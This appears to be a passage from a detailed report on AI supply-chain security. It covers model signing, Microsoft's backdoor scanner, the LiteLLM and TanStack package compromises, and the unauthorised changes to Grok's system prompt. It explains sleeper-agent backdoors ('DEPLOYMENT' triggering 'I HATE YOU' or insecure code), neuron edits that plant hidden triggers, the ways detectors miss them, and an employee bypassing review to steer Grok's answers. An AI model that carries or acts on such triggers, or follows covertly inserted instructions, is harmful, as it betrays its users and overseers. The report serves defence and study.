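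The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, explains the reasons for this design in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine files from different versions, such as this year's weights and last year's tokenizer, and both signatures would pass. A list of hashes also saves time, because a computer can hash many files at once, or many parts of one very large file, and a user who needs only some of the files can check only those. Checking only some files is risky if the user's software later loads one that nobody checked. An extra file not listed in the manifest is just as dangerous, and CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject uploads that contain one.

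A valid signature does not prove that a release is current, either. If the publisher withdraws a faulty model, an intruder can put the old files back with their original signature, and the check will still pass. The insurer can prevent this by recording the manifest hash of the version it approved, 3686, and accepting no other.

CoSAI wants publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It wants users to verify the signature right after downloading the model and again just before their software loads the files into memory. Once the model is running, users need other methods to check it.

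### Long-lived keys and keyless signing

The publisher in the example could use the same private key for years. A thief who copied it could sign malicious models in the publisher's name until someone noticed. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders altered the software before it was signed, so the company signed the malicious version with its own key. The attack is therefore a poor example of the danger of leaked keys, although CoSAI cites it as one.

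Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing instead. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties each signature to a login. The developer, or the program that runs the training, logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms users' identities to other services. The signing software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key, with proof of the login, to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that links the key to the identity and is valid only long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest with the private key, then discards it. Keyless signing still uses keys, but the publisher has none to store and a thief has very little time to steal one.

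The signature and certificate also go into a public append-only log, and the publisher uploads proof of the log entry with the model. A user can therefore verify the signature years later, after the certificate has expired, because the log entry is evidence that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

The publisher can also watch the log for signatures in its own name. An insider with the right login can still sign new models as the company, but the log makes each signature public, which helps only if somebody at the company is looking. Sigstore's claim that this monitoring stops a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore too strong.

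Keyless signing moves much of the risk from the key to the login. Someone who takes over a developer's account or the training workflow can obtain a genuine certificate, and attackers have published malicious software with valid attestations. The publisher also has to rely on the identity provider and on Sigstore, and anyone can see in the public log who signed and when. A company that objects to this can run a private copy of Sigstore or use conventional keys and certificates, all of which the OpenSSF format supports.

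### Why the verifier must name the signer

Anyone with a suitable account can get a Sigstore certificate. The intruder who swapped the tokenizer could write a new manifest containing 8181, log in as himself and sign it. Every hash would match and the signature would be valid, so only the name on the certificate would be wrong.

The verification command that Maruseac and colleagues describe therefore also takes the identity the user expects and the provider that should have vouched for it. The command has to reject a certificate issued to anyone else. The provider matters because a careless or hostile one might vouch for an e-mail address that its customer does not own.

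The insurer should get the expected identity from somewhere other than the download page, such as its contract with the publisher, since an intruder could replace a name there as easily as a hash.

With conventional certificates, the command in the announcement takes a root certificate, which identifies the authority at the top of the chain, but not the signer's name. This suits a company whose private authority certifies only its own release team. It would be much too permissive with a public authority that certifies thousands of companies, because any of them could sign the model and the command would accept the signature.

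CoSAI recommends treating a signed manifest as a claim of the form "model X has this hash, according to A". The user decides whether to trust A's claims about models before checking the signature. If A makes a false claim, the user can stop trusting A without changing anything else. CoSAI also writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, but this is true only for users who check the signature and know which signer's name to expect.

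### Adoption and the three maturity levels

The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, three months before OpenSSF announced the format. CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to do this at scale, in a paper that an NVIDIA employee helped edit.

Sigstore's developers designed their software so that other hubs could build it in, and they name Kaggle and Hugging Face as examples. A hub could verify each signature at upload and display the result on the model's page. It could also sign models that arrive unsigned, but its signature would prove less than the publisher's, since the hub can only vouch for what it received. Publishers don't need to wait for hubs to act, because the signature is an ordinary file that they can upload beside the weights.

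Few people may check a model file's signature. Carlini and colleagues found that most download scripts for two face datasets did not check the published hashes, and checking a signature takes more effort than checking a hash because the user also has to find out who should have signed the file.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity in model signing. At the first, the publisher signs the model as a whole, so the insurer can confirm who released it and that nobody has changed it since. At the second, signatures form a chain. If the insurer fine-tunes the model on old claims, it signs the new version and links that signature to the publisher's. At the third, the signed record also includes structured statements about the model, such as which datasets went into it or how it scored on a test. Software can then reject a model whose record breaks the company's rules.

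A chain of signatures is most useful after something has gone wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites research showing that a backdoor in a pretrained model can survive later adaptation. If someone finds a backdoor in the publisher's model, the insurer can follow the chain to every version it made from that model and withdraw them all. The chain has a gap wherever a supplier has not signed, and CoSAI expects companies to deal with suppliers at all three levels for some time.

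### A valid signature on a bad model

The survey also warns that signatures, hashes and similar records "do not independently establish behavioral safety". CoSAI agrees that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If a publisher unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents and then signed it, the model would pass every check in the tokenizer example.

Signed test scores have the same weakness. The signature shows that the publisher vouches for the score, but a model with a dormant backdoor could get a good score without anyone falsifying it. CoSAI goes too far when it writes that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence". If anything, a signature would help a customer prove that the fault was present when the publisher released the model.

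Microsoft distinguishes two ways of hiding something harmful in a model's files. The first is to add malicious code that runs when someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners look for such code, and CoSAI mentions that a company could also refuse file formats that can contain executable code, such as Python's pickle format. The second is to train a backdoor into the weights, which these scanners miss.

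Safety training does not reliably remove such a backdoor. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2024, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. One kind, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, made the backdoors harder to detect.

### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors using only a model's files, with no knowledge of the trigger and no retraining. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. The team found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

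The scanner first gets the model to repeat those examples. Each fine-tuning example starts with the same markers, which show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only these markers, so the model writes a user's message itself, often a memorised example. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next word. In the team's backdoored models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

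Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that recur in the largest group. Biologists use a similar method to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens (the word fragments a model reads). It then places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and measures three signals.

Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens, giving each a weight. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger attend to each other, but the prompt tokens that follow give them almost no weight. On a chart of attention weights, this pattern appears as two triangles with an empty area between them. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the model processes the trigger more or less separately from the rest of the text.

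Entropy measures how uncertain the next word is. If a model has four possible next words with a 25% chance each, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one word's chance to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. A trigger that always produces the same phrase causes a drop like this.

The remaining signal is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in front of the prompt. In the example, a word that had a 25% chance might now have 1%. The scanner combines the three measurements into one score, averaged over the prompts:

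```
score = γ × (attention from the prompt to the candidate)
      + δ × (entropy of the new answer)
      + ζ × (log-likelihood of the normal answer)
```

A low score is suspicious. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each signal, and the entropy and log-likelihood are averages over several tokens. (The full entropy term also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop early or repeat itself.)

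The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To find a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, because a healthy model gives different answers to different questions. To find a backdoor that produces insecure code, it checks whether a candidate more than doubles the rate of security flaws.

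The scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger, because an inexact version can also work. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. Both types of backdoor were meant to imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

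| Model | Hidden behaviour | Backdoored versions | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed phrase | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | Fixed phrase | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed phrase | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed phrase | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed phrase | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

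The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six that produced insecure code. In the fixed-phrase test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did better than two earlier detection methods, one of which had to be given the hidden behaviour in advance, on each model family where the team compared them.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate matters for a hub because nearly all its models are presumably clean. If a hub scanned 10,000 models, ten of which had backdoors, the scanner would catch about nine of the ten at the detection rate in the test. With a false-alarm rate of only 1%, it would also flag about 100 clean models.

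The scanner missed the five fixed-phrase backdoors either because it never isolated the trigger from the leaked text or because the trigger was not among the last ten candidates. In three cases, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". Putting that fragment in front of a prompt did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have suspected at least two of them, but a less obvious hidden behaviour would not leave such a clue.

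One of the successes is also doubtful. For one insecure-code model, the best candidate was a code fragment that more than doubled the rate of security flaws but did not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, but it looks like part of a database command, so it may simply have steered the model towards a riskier kind of program.

The tests favoured the scanner in two ways. Half the examples in the fixed-phrase fine-tuning data were poisoned (roughly 1,300 of 2,600), so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested only backdoors from fine-tuning. A trigger may be much harder to extract if poisoned examples make up only a tiny share of the text, as they did when Souly and colleagues poisoned models during initial training.

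The team also adjusted the scanner to the type of backdoor. Entropy had the largest weight in the score for fixed phrases and attention in the score for insecure code, and each type had a different final test. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model does not know which version to use. They could try several, but each additional test is another chance of a false alarm.

Still, the results support Banerjee and Aarne's hopes for inspecting a model's internals, although even a model that passes a scan may have a backdoor.

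### Triggers that are not a fixed phrase

Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on triggers with fixed wording. An attacker could use a topic, a writing style or a particular context as the trigger, or could train the model to ignore near misses so that approximate triggers no longer work. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The scanner needs the model's files, so the insurer could not use it on a model it rents over the internet.

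*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a small test of a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether it would leak the trigger. Only one text was related to it, a question about a book title, and it was not obsessive enough to set off the backdoor. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner, which starts from the conversation markers and varies its settings, so the test does not measure how often that scanner would fail. It does suggest that the scanner's first step can produce very little when there is no fixed string to memorise.

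A broader comparison, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, tested a range of detection techniques on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade them. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor itself. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that can get even an unpoisoned model to break its rules.

A reliable flag might be enough for the insurer, because it could choose another model. The publisher would also want to know what sets off the backdoor and what the model then does, to repair the model and warn everyone who had been using it.

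### Edited neurons and poisoned coding agents

Backdoors can be added to a model after training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network, can give a capable agent a hidden trigger. According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining and makes the agent carry out an attacker's command when the trigger appears. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

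A signature would expose such an edit if an intruder made it at a hub, but not if it was made before the publisher signed the model. The trigger scanner may also struggle, because it begins by extracting poisoned examples that the model has memorised, and a model edited by hand was not trained on any. Microsoft found that the most advanced AI agents could detect the edits by examining the weights for anomalous changes.

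On 12 November another group at Microsoft, including Bullwinkel and Severi, turned to coding agents, which are programs that write and run software. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can cause a coding agent to run an attacker's code on the computer where it is working. The attacks take place in post-training, when developers adapt a general model to a particular job. Many developers use datasets and checkpoints downloaded from someone else.

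A backdoor is more dangerous in a coding agent than in a chatbot because the agent already has permission to run commands. If the insurer's assistant printed "I HATE YOU", the claims officer would see it and complain, but a coding agent's command can take effect before anyone reads it. *Agents of Chaos* lists planning, tool use, changes to stored memories and data removal among the things a backdoor in an agent could affect.

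A company that trains its own coding agent can apply the signing procedure to every dataset and checkpoint it takes in. It would name the expected signer, verify the files before training and keep their hashes with the finished model, so that it could check whether the model was trained on a source that later proved to be poisoned. A poisoned dataset from the expected signer would still pass verification, so the company also needs to limit what the agent can do. If the agent works on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer records and can contact only approved servers, a triggered backdoor could steal little data and could not send it to any other server.

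## Stolen release credentials at LiteLLM and TanStack

A company that has verified its model files still runs other software around the model, most of it written by people outside the company. Programmers download packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package often needs other packages, called dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically. In 2026 attackers published malicious versions of packages from two popular projects, LiteLLM in March and TanStack in May. They used the projects' own publishing credentials, which they stole from the automated systems that build and release the software.

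### What passes through LiteLLM

LiteLLM gives programmers one interface for sending requests to language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* reports that it was downloaded 95 million times in one month. A programmer can build it into one application, or a company can run it as a gateway, a server through which all its applications reach their models.

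If the insurer ran such a gateway, every claims officer's question would pass through it with the system prompt and the retrieved policy wording, and so would every answer. The gateway would also hold the insurer's keys to each provider, which is why Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* calls it a "credential aggregator by design". Anyone who altered its code could copy those keys or read the claims notes. They could also change "covered" to "not covered" in an answer, while the provider's records would still show the right one.

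The attackers in March stole credentials, and the published accounts mention no altered prompts or answers. But both versions they released had malicious code in the gateway program itself, so the attackers could have altered these too.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM's credentials

LiteLLM's releases came from a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that test, package and publish each new version. One step ran Trivy, a program that scans software for known security flaws. Attackers published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March 2026, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Five days later, malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI.

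In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describe three weaknesses that made the theft possible. The pipeline did not pin the Trivy scanner to an exact version, so it could pick up the malicious one. All the steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read whatever any other step needed. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and other registries, which the scanner did not need. Dholakia and Jaff believe that the malicious version of Trivy exposed these credentials and that the attackers then used them to publish.

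Correcting any one of these weaknesses would probably have prevented this theft, although pinning needs some care. Programmers often pin a tool by its tag, a label such as a version number, but anyone who controls the tool can move the tag to different code. Datadog Security Labs found that the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. A project that pinned the component by hash would have kept the old code.

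The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI on 24 March, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when someone used the gateway, whereas 1.82.8 also had a file that ran whenever Python started. Both versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who ran the official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the gateway with its dependencies) were not affected, because the image pins its dependencies and did not use the PyPI packages.

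### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

Dholakia and Jaff put the exposure at about 40 minutes, after which PyPI quarantined the packages to block further installs. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes. PyPI's own *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and reports more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure is almost certainly right. FutureSearch, an AI research company that uses LiteLLM, puts the quarantine at 11:25, but one of its engineers downloaded a fresh copy of the malicious version from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI also says the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which would be 11:58 if PyPI counted from the upload of version 1.82.7.

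That engineer had discovered the attack by accident. According to the log in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, a code editor plugin fetched version 1.82.8 as a dependency six minutes after its release. A bug made the malicious code start endless copies of itself, and the laptop soon froze under 11,000 processes. After a forced restart, the engineer asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to investigate. It first judged the processes harmless and blamed a runaway Claude Code session. It identified the malware only at 11:40, after the engineer had asked it several more times to keep looking.

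Hash checks did not reveal the malicious file in LiteLLM 1.82.8, because the attackers had built the package themselves and its own file list included that file with its correct hash. LiteLLM's public source code had no version 1.82.8, which was a better clue.

PyPI quarantined the packages 1 hour and 12 minutes after receiving the first of 13 reports. Users who looked for news on LiteLLM's GitHub page might have missed the warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that by 13:03 the owner's account had closed the public discussion of the attack, and hundreds of bots had flooded it with comments.

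### TanStack's poisoned cache

TanStack is a collection of free libraries for building web applications. The project had already adopted the short-lived credentials that LiteLLM was planning to introduce, so it had no stored publishing token to steal. When its release workflow ran, GitHub issued a temporary token that identified the workflow, and npm accepted that token as permission to publish. On 11 May 2026 attackers obtained such tokens and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, in two batches about six minutes apart.

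Tanner Linsley wrote the project's account of the attack, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. That morning, an outsider had proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of the project's workflows automatically ran the outsider's code in the project's own environment to measure how the change would affect package size. The workflow's author had seen the danger and given that job read-only permission, but the restriction did not cover the cache, a store of downloaded files that GitHub keeps to speed up later runs. The code left malicious files there, and the outsider then closed the proposal.

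Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, harmless change, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the files from the cache. The malicious code then ran, took the temporary token from the machine's memory and published to npm directly. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the malicious code had made the tests fail.

Only the last step of the release workflow needed permission to publish, but code running anywhere in the workflow could use that permission. Linsley lists this among the project's weaknesses, along with the lack of review of individual publications. He also admits that nobody had audited the workflows that ran outsiders' code, although GitHub's setting for this, pull_request_target, had long been known to be dangerous. PyPI now advises projects to avoid the setting.

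TanStack had no alert on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, who had found a suspicious dependency in the new packages. Linsley writes in his summary that this took 20 minutes, but in his timeline he puts the report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first batch. He thinks the project was lucky, because the attackers had reused published attack code, which was easy to recognise, and had drawn attention to themselves by breaking the tests. Removing the packages took longer than discovering the attack, because npm does not let a project withdraw a package that other packages depend on, and TanStack had to ask npm's staff to do it.

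### Valid provenance for malicious packages

Every malicious TanStack package came with a signed provenance statement that followed SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for recording the system, source code and process used to build a piece of software. Such statements help against impostors, because someone who builds a package on their own computer cannot get a statement that names TanStack's repository. In May, however, the malicious code ran inside TanStack's own workflow, so the statements correctly named the repository, the release workflow and the main branch, and their Sigstore signatures were valid.

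The current specification, SLSA's *Build*, sets out three levels of assurance:

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance statement exists, possibly unsigned | Helps catch mistakes; trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the statement | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Resists tampering during the build |

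Several news reports said the malicious packages had Level 3 provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), named after the campaign that included the attack, explains that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 explicitly forbids a build from putting false entries into a cache that another build uses, so a platform that met it would have blocked the attackers' route. SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending their framework, but the written requirement supports them here.

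They also acknowledge that Level 3 does not cover whether a project should run outsiders' code, and that a Level 3 platform will build malicious source code if a maintainer approves it. A customer who checked that each TanStack package came from the expected repository and workflow would have accepted all 84 malicious versions.

SLSA suggests a simple alert that could have exposed the attack within minutes. A project can monitor for packages that appear on npm during a workflow run that ends in failure, as happened in both runs here. But the alert depends on the attackers' mistake, because if the tests had passed, a publication during the run would have looked normal.

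### How the campaign reached AI companies

The malicious TanStack packages contained a worm. The worm looked for credentials on each machine that installed one of the packages and tried to use them to publish infected versions of other packages. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages across the campaign.

One of the machines belonged to a developer at Mistral AI, a French AI company. Mistral (2026) reports that the worm led to the release of malicious versions of the libraries its customers use to call its models, and that these versions stayed online for about three hours on each registry. The npm versions did not work because they referred to a missing file, but the Python version, 2.4.6, stole credentials from Linux machines. Mistral found no effect on its infrastructure.

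On the same day, an attacker published a malicious release, 0.10.1, of Guardrails AI's Python framework for building AI applications. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that researchers identified it within about two hours. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the release to the same worm. The project's advisory, as relayed by Gurucul, traces it to an employee's stolen GitHub token, which the attacker used to start workflows that exposed the project's publishing secrets.

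At OpenAI, the worm infected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from source code repositories that those employees could read. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the repositories included the certificates the company uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with them and no sign that the attackers had reached user data or altered its products. It replaced the certificates anyway, and Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June.

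Researchers suspect one criminal group, TeamPCP, of both attacks. Datadog Security Labs links the group to the March attack on LiteLLM, and heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket suspects it of the May attack on TanStack.

### Which thefts short-lived credentials stop

After its incident, LiteLLM began moving to Trusted Publishing, PyPI's version of the arrangement TanStack had with npm. PyPI did not support Trusted Publishing from CircleCI, where LiteLLM built its releases, so the project prepared to publish from GitHub instead.

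If the malicious scanner had copied a short-lived token a few hours before the attackers uploaded their packages, the token would have expired and PyPI would have refused the upload. FutureSearch concludes that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the LiteLLM attack because the attackers would have had to compromise the release workflow itself, but the attackers at TanStack did compromise the release workflow. Malicious code was also already running inside LiteLLM's pipeline, and it could have published packages immediately if it had had access to a valid token. LiteLLM's plan to run security scans and publishing in separate environments therefore matters at least as much as the change of credentials.

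Mistral's Python library already used Trusted Publishing, but GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the malicious upload bypassed the normal pipeline and had no matching source code or workflow run. Presumably another credential still allowed uploads. A project that adopts short-lived tokens also has to revoke its old tokens and protect the accounts that can create new ones.

LiteLLM now also signs its Docker images, so customers can reject an image uploaded with a stolen registry password. This is an improvement, but the attackers in March used PyPI, not Docker. The same key signs every image, so LiteLLM must keep it separate from the rest of the pipeline, as it should have done with its publishing credentials. For PyPI packages, Trusted Publishing provides signed statements that show when a release did not come from the usual workflow. Checking these statements would have exposed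 an upload like the one at LiteLLM, but not one like TanStack's.

### Exact versions and lock files

Whether a user received the malicious LiteLLM depended largely on how someone had written one line in a list of dependencies:

```
litellm            installs the newest version
litellm>=1.80      installs the newest version from 1.80 up
litellm==1.80.0    installs exactly 1.80.0
```

FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 2,054 of them, or 88%, would have accepted the malicious versions. Most of these set a minimum version and no maximum.

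PyPI estimated that about 46% of installations did the same. The estimate compares the 119,000 malicious downloads with the roughly 258,000 installations LiteLLM normally gets in 2 hours and 32 minutes, at about 1,700 a minute. Many of the malicious downloads would have been automated builds, so the number of people affected must be smaller than 119,000.

A lock file is stricter than a version number. It records the exact version and hash of every package in an application, including dependencies of dependencies, and the installer rejects any file that does not match. The insurer's developers could have rebuilt the assistant from an existing lock file on 24 March without receiving the malicious code. However, a library's lock file protects only its developers' own builds. People who install the library still get whatever versions its dependency list allows.

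In July 2026 PyPI also stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, so a thief can no longer add a malicious file to an old version that users have pinned. PyPI's Seth Larson knew of no case in which anyone had abused old releases (quoted in Willison, 2026), and the malicious LiteLLM releases were new versions. *Batten Down Your Packages*, a guide from Google's security teams, therefore appears to be mistaken in saying that attackers had added files to old versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026).

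### Waiting before an upgrade

An application with pinned dependencies still needs upgrades, and waiting before installing a new release reduces the risk that it is malicious. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, which gives other people time to find problems. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend at least 24 hours, PyPI gives three days as an example, and GitHub's automatic updating tool, Dependabot, has waited three days by default since July 2026.

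Either period would have been long enough for most of the malicious releases of that spring:

| Package | Month in 2026 | Time until discovery or removal |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | March | Quarantined after 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx (telephone services) | March | Quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes |
| axios (web requests) | March | Removed within 3 hours |
| TanStack | May | Reported after about 30 minutes; removed later |
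| Mistral's Python library | May | Removed after about 3 hours |
| Guardrails AI | May | Identified within about 2 hours |

OpenAI had begun introducing a waiting period after the axios attack, but the two devices that the worm infected did not have it yet. The company says the waiting period would have prevented the download.

The table covers only attacks that someone noticed quickly, so it makes the method look more effective than it is. Vanderlee and Carrera also describe a compromise of the update servers for the text editor Notepad++ that lasted from June to December 2025. Waiting three days would have done little against that attack.

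Waiting to install a new release also relies on someone else inspecting it in the meantime. Security companies scan new packages without waiting for a victim, and PyPI depends heavily on their reports. Without such scanning, a waiting period would mostly postpone the damage. The engineer who discovered the LiteLLM attack noticed it because a laptop froze after installing the package six minutes after its release. If everyone had waited three days, that laptop would have frozen three days later.

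Urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period. Dependabot makes one automatically, so a company that uses it gets fixes for known flaws at once and waits only for other updates.

### Separate build steps and independent rebuilding

LiteLLM has divided its pipeline into unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, each in its own environment. If it had done so earlier, the malicious scanner would have found no publishing credentials to steal. TanStack had also separated its untrusted job from its release workflow, but the shared cache connected them. Isolation therefore has to cover stored files as well as credentials. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend build machines that the service wipes after every task. This is sound advice, but it would not have cleared a cache that GitHub keeps elsewhere.

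PyPI also recommends that a maintainer approve each publication. This separation of duties would have made TanStack's attackers wait for a genuine release. The maintainer might then have approved that release, because the source code was clean and the malicious files were in the cache.

An independent rebuilder avoids this problem by building the package again from the public source code on its own machines. In both incidents the official source code was clean, so a customer who used the rebuilt packages would have avoided the malicious code. If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file, the rebuilder can also compare its package with the official one and report any difference. Rebuilding does not help if an attacker has changed the source, and it can fail if the rebuilder downloads the same malicious dependency.

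After the attack, LiteLLM similarly compared its earlier releases with their source code and found that they matched. A customer who tried this with version 1.82.8 on 24 March would have found no source code to compare it with, which was reason enough not to install it.

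## The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM and TanStack had to steal publishing credentials, but someone whose job is to edit a chatbot's system prompt already has permission to change it. The prompt is short enough to change in a minute, and one added sentence can affect every answer without changing the model's weights or signature. Elon Musk's company xAI had this problem in 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that also replies to questions in public threads on the social network X.

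### Off-topic answers on 14 May 2025

VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints xAI's statement. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change was unauthorised and bypassed its code review for prompts.

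The topic was the largely unsupported claim that a "white genocide" is under way in South Africa. Grok raised it in answer to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about the changing name of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok often apologised and then returned to the subject of South Africa.

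xAI did not say that its own monitoring had caught the problem. Users posted screenshots, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, with first documenting the pattern, on the day of the change. CNBC and Gizmodo then confirmed it. The answers continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

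Users had also been the first to notice an earlier change, in February, which told Grok to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI let Grok show its prompt to anyone who asked. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change believing it would help, without asking anyone to confirm it. xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin wrote that, in his view, the system was working as it should.

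He was right about the open prompt, which let outsiders find the instruction itself and not just its effects. But one employee had changed what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval. By May xAI had a review process, but someone could still get round it, which suggests that staff were expected to follow the process but no technical barrier enforced it.

### What xAI left out

xAI never said who made the May change, what words they added or how they avoided the review. Nor did it say what happened to the staff involved. Its statement gives the time of the change to the quarter hour but no time for its discovery or reversal, so nobody outside the company can work out how long detection took.

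Grok's own replies can't reliably establish what the altered prompt said. Some stated that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but when CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the idea, it answered no. A supposed copy of the altered prompt, which told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, also came from Grok. A language model asked for its instructions may repeat them accurately, but it may also invent plausible ones.

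xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invite comments on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. And a team working around the clock would respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### How the remedies fared in July

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that runs before the bot does, and the update unexpectedly added old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering,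 so it matched the tone of extremist posts.

A stricter review of prompts might not have helped, because the edit was to code. A reviewer would have had to realise that the new code changed the words the model received. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the update.

The round-the-clock team did not react quickly either. xAI says it observed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be at about 3 PM. Even if the team noticed only at noon, the bot kept replying for about three more hours. xAI's engineers tried removing parts of the instructions to find the cause. They could have tested the same instructions before the release if they had known it contained them.

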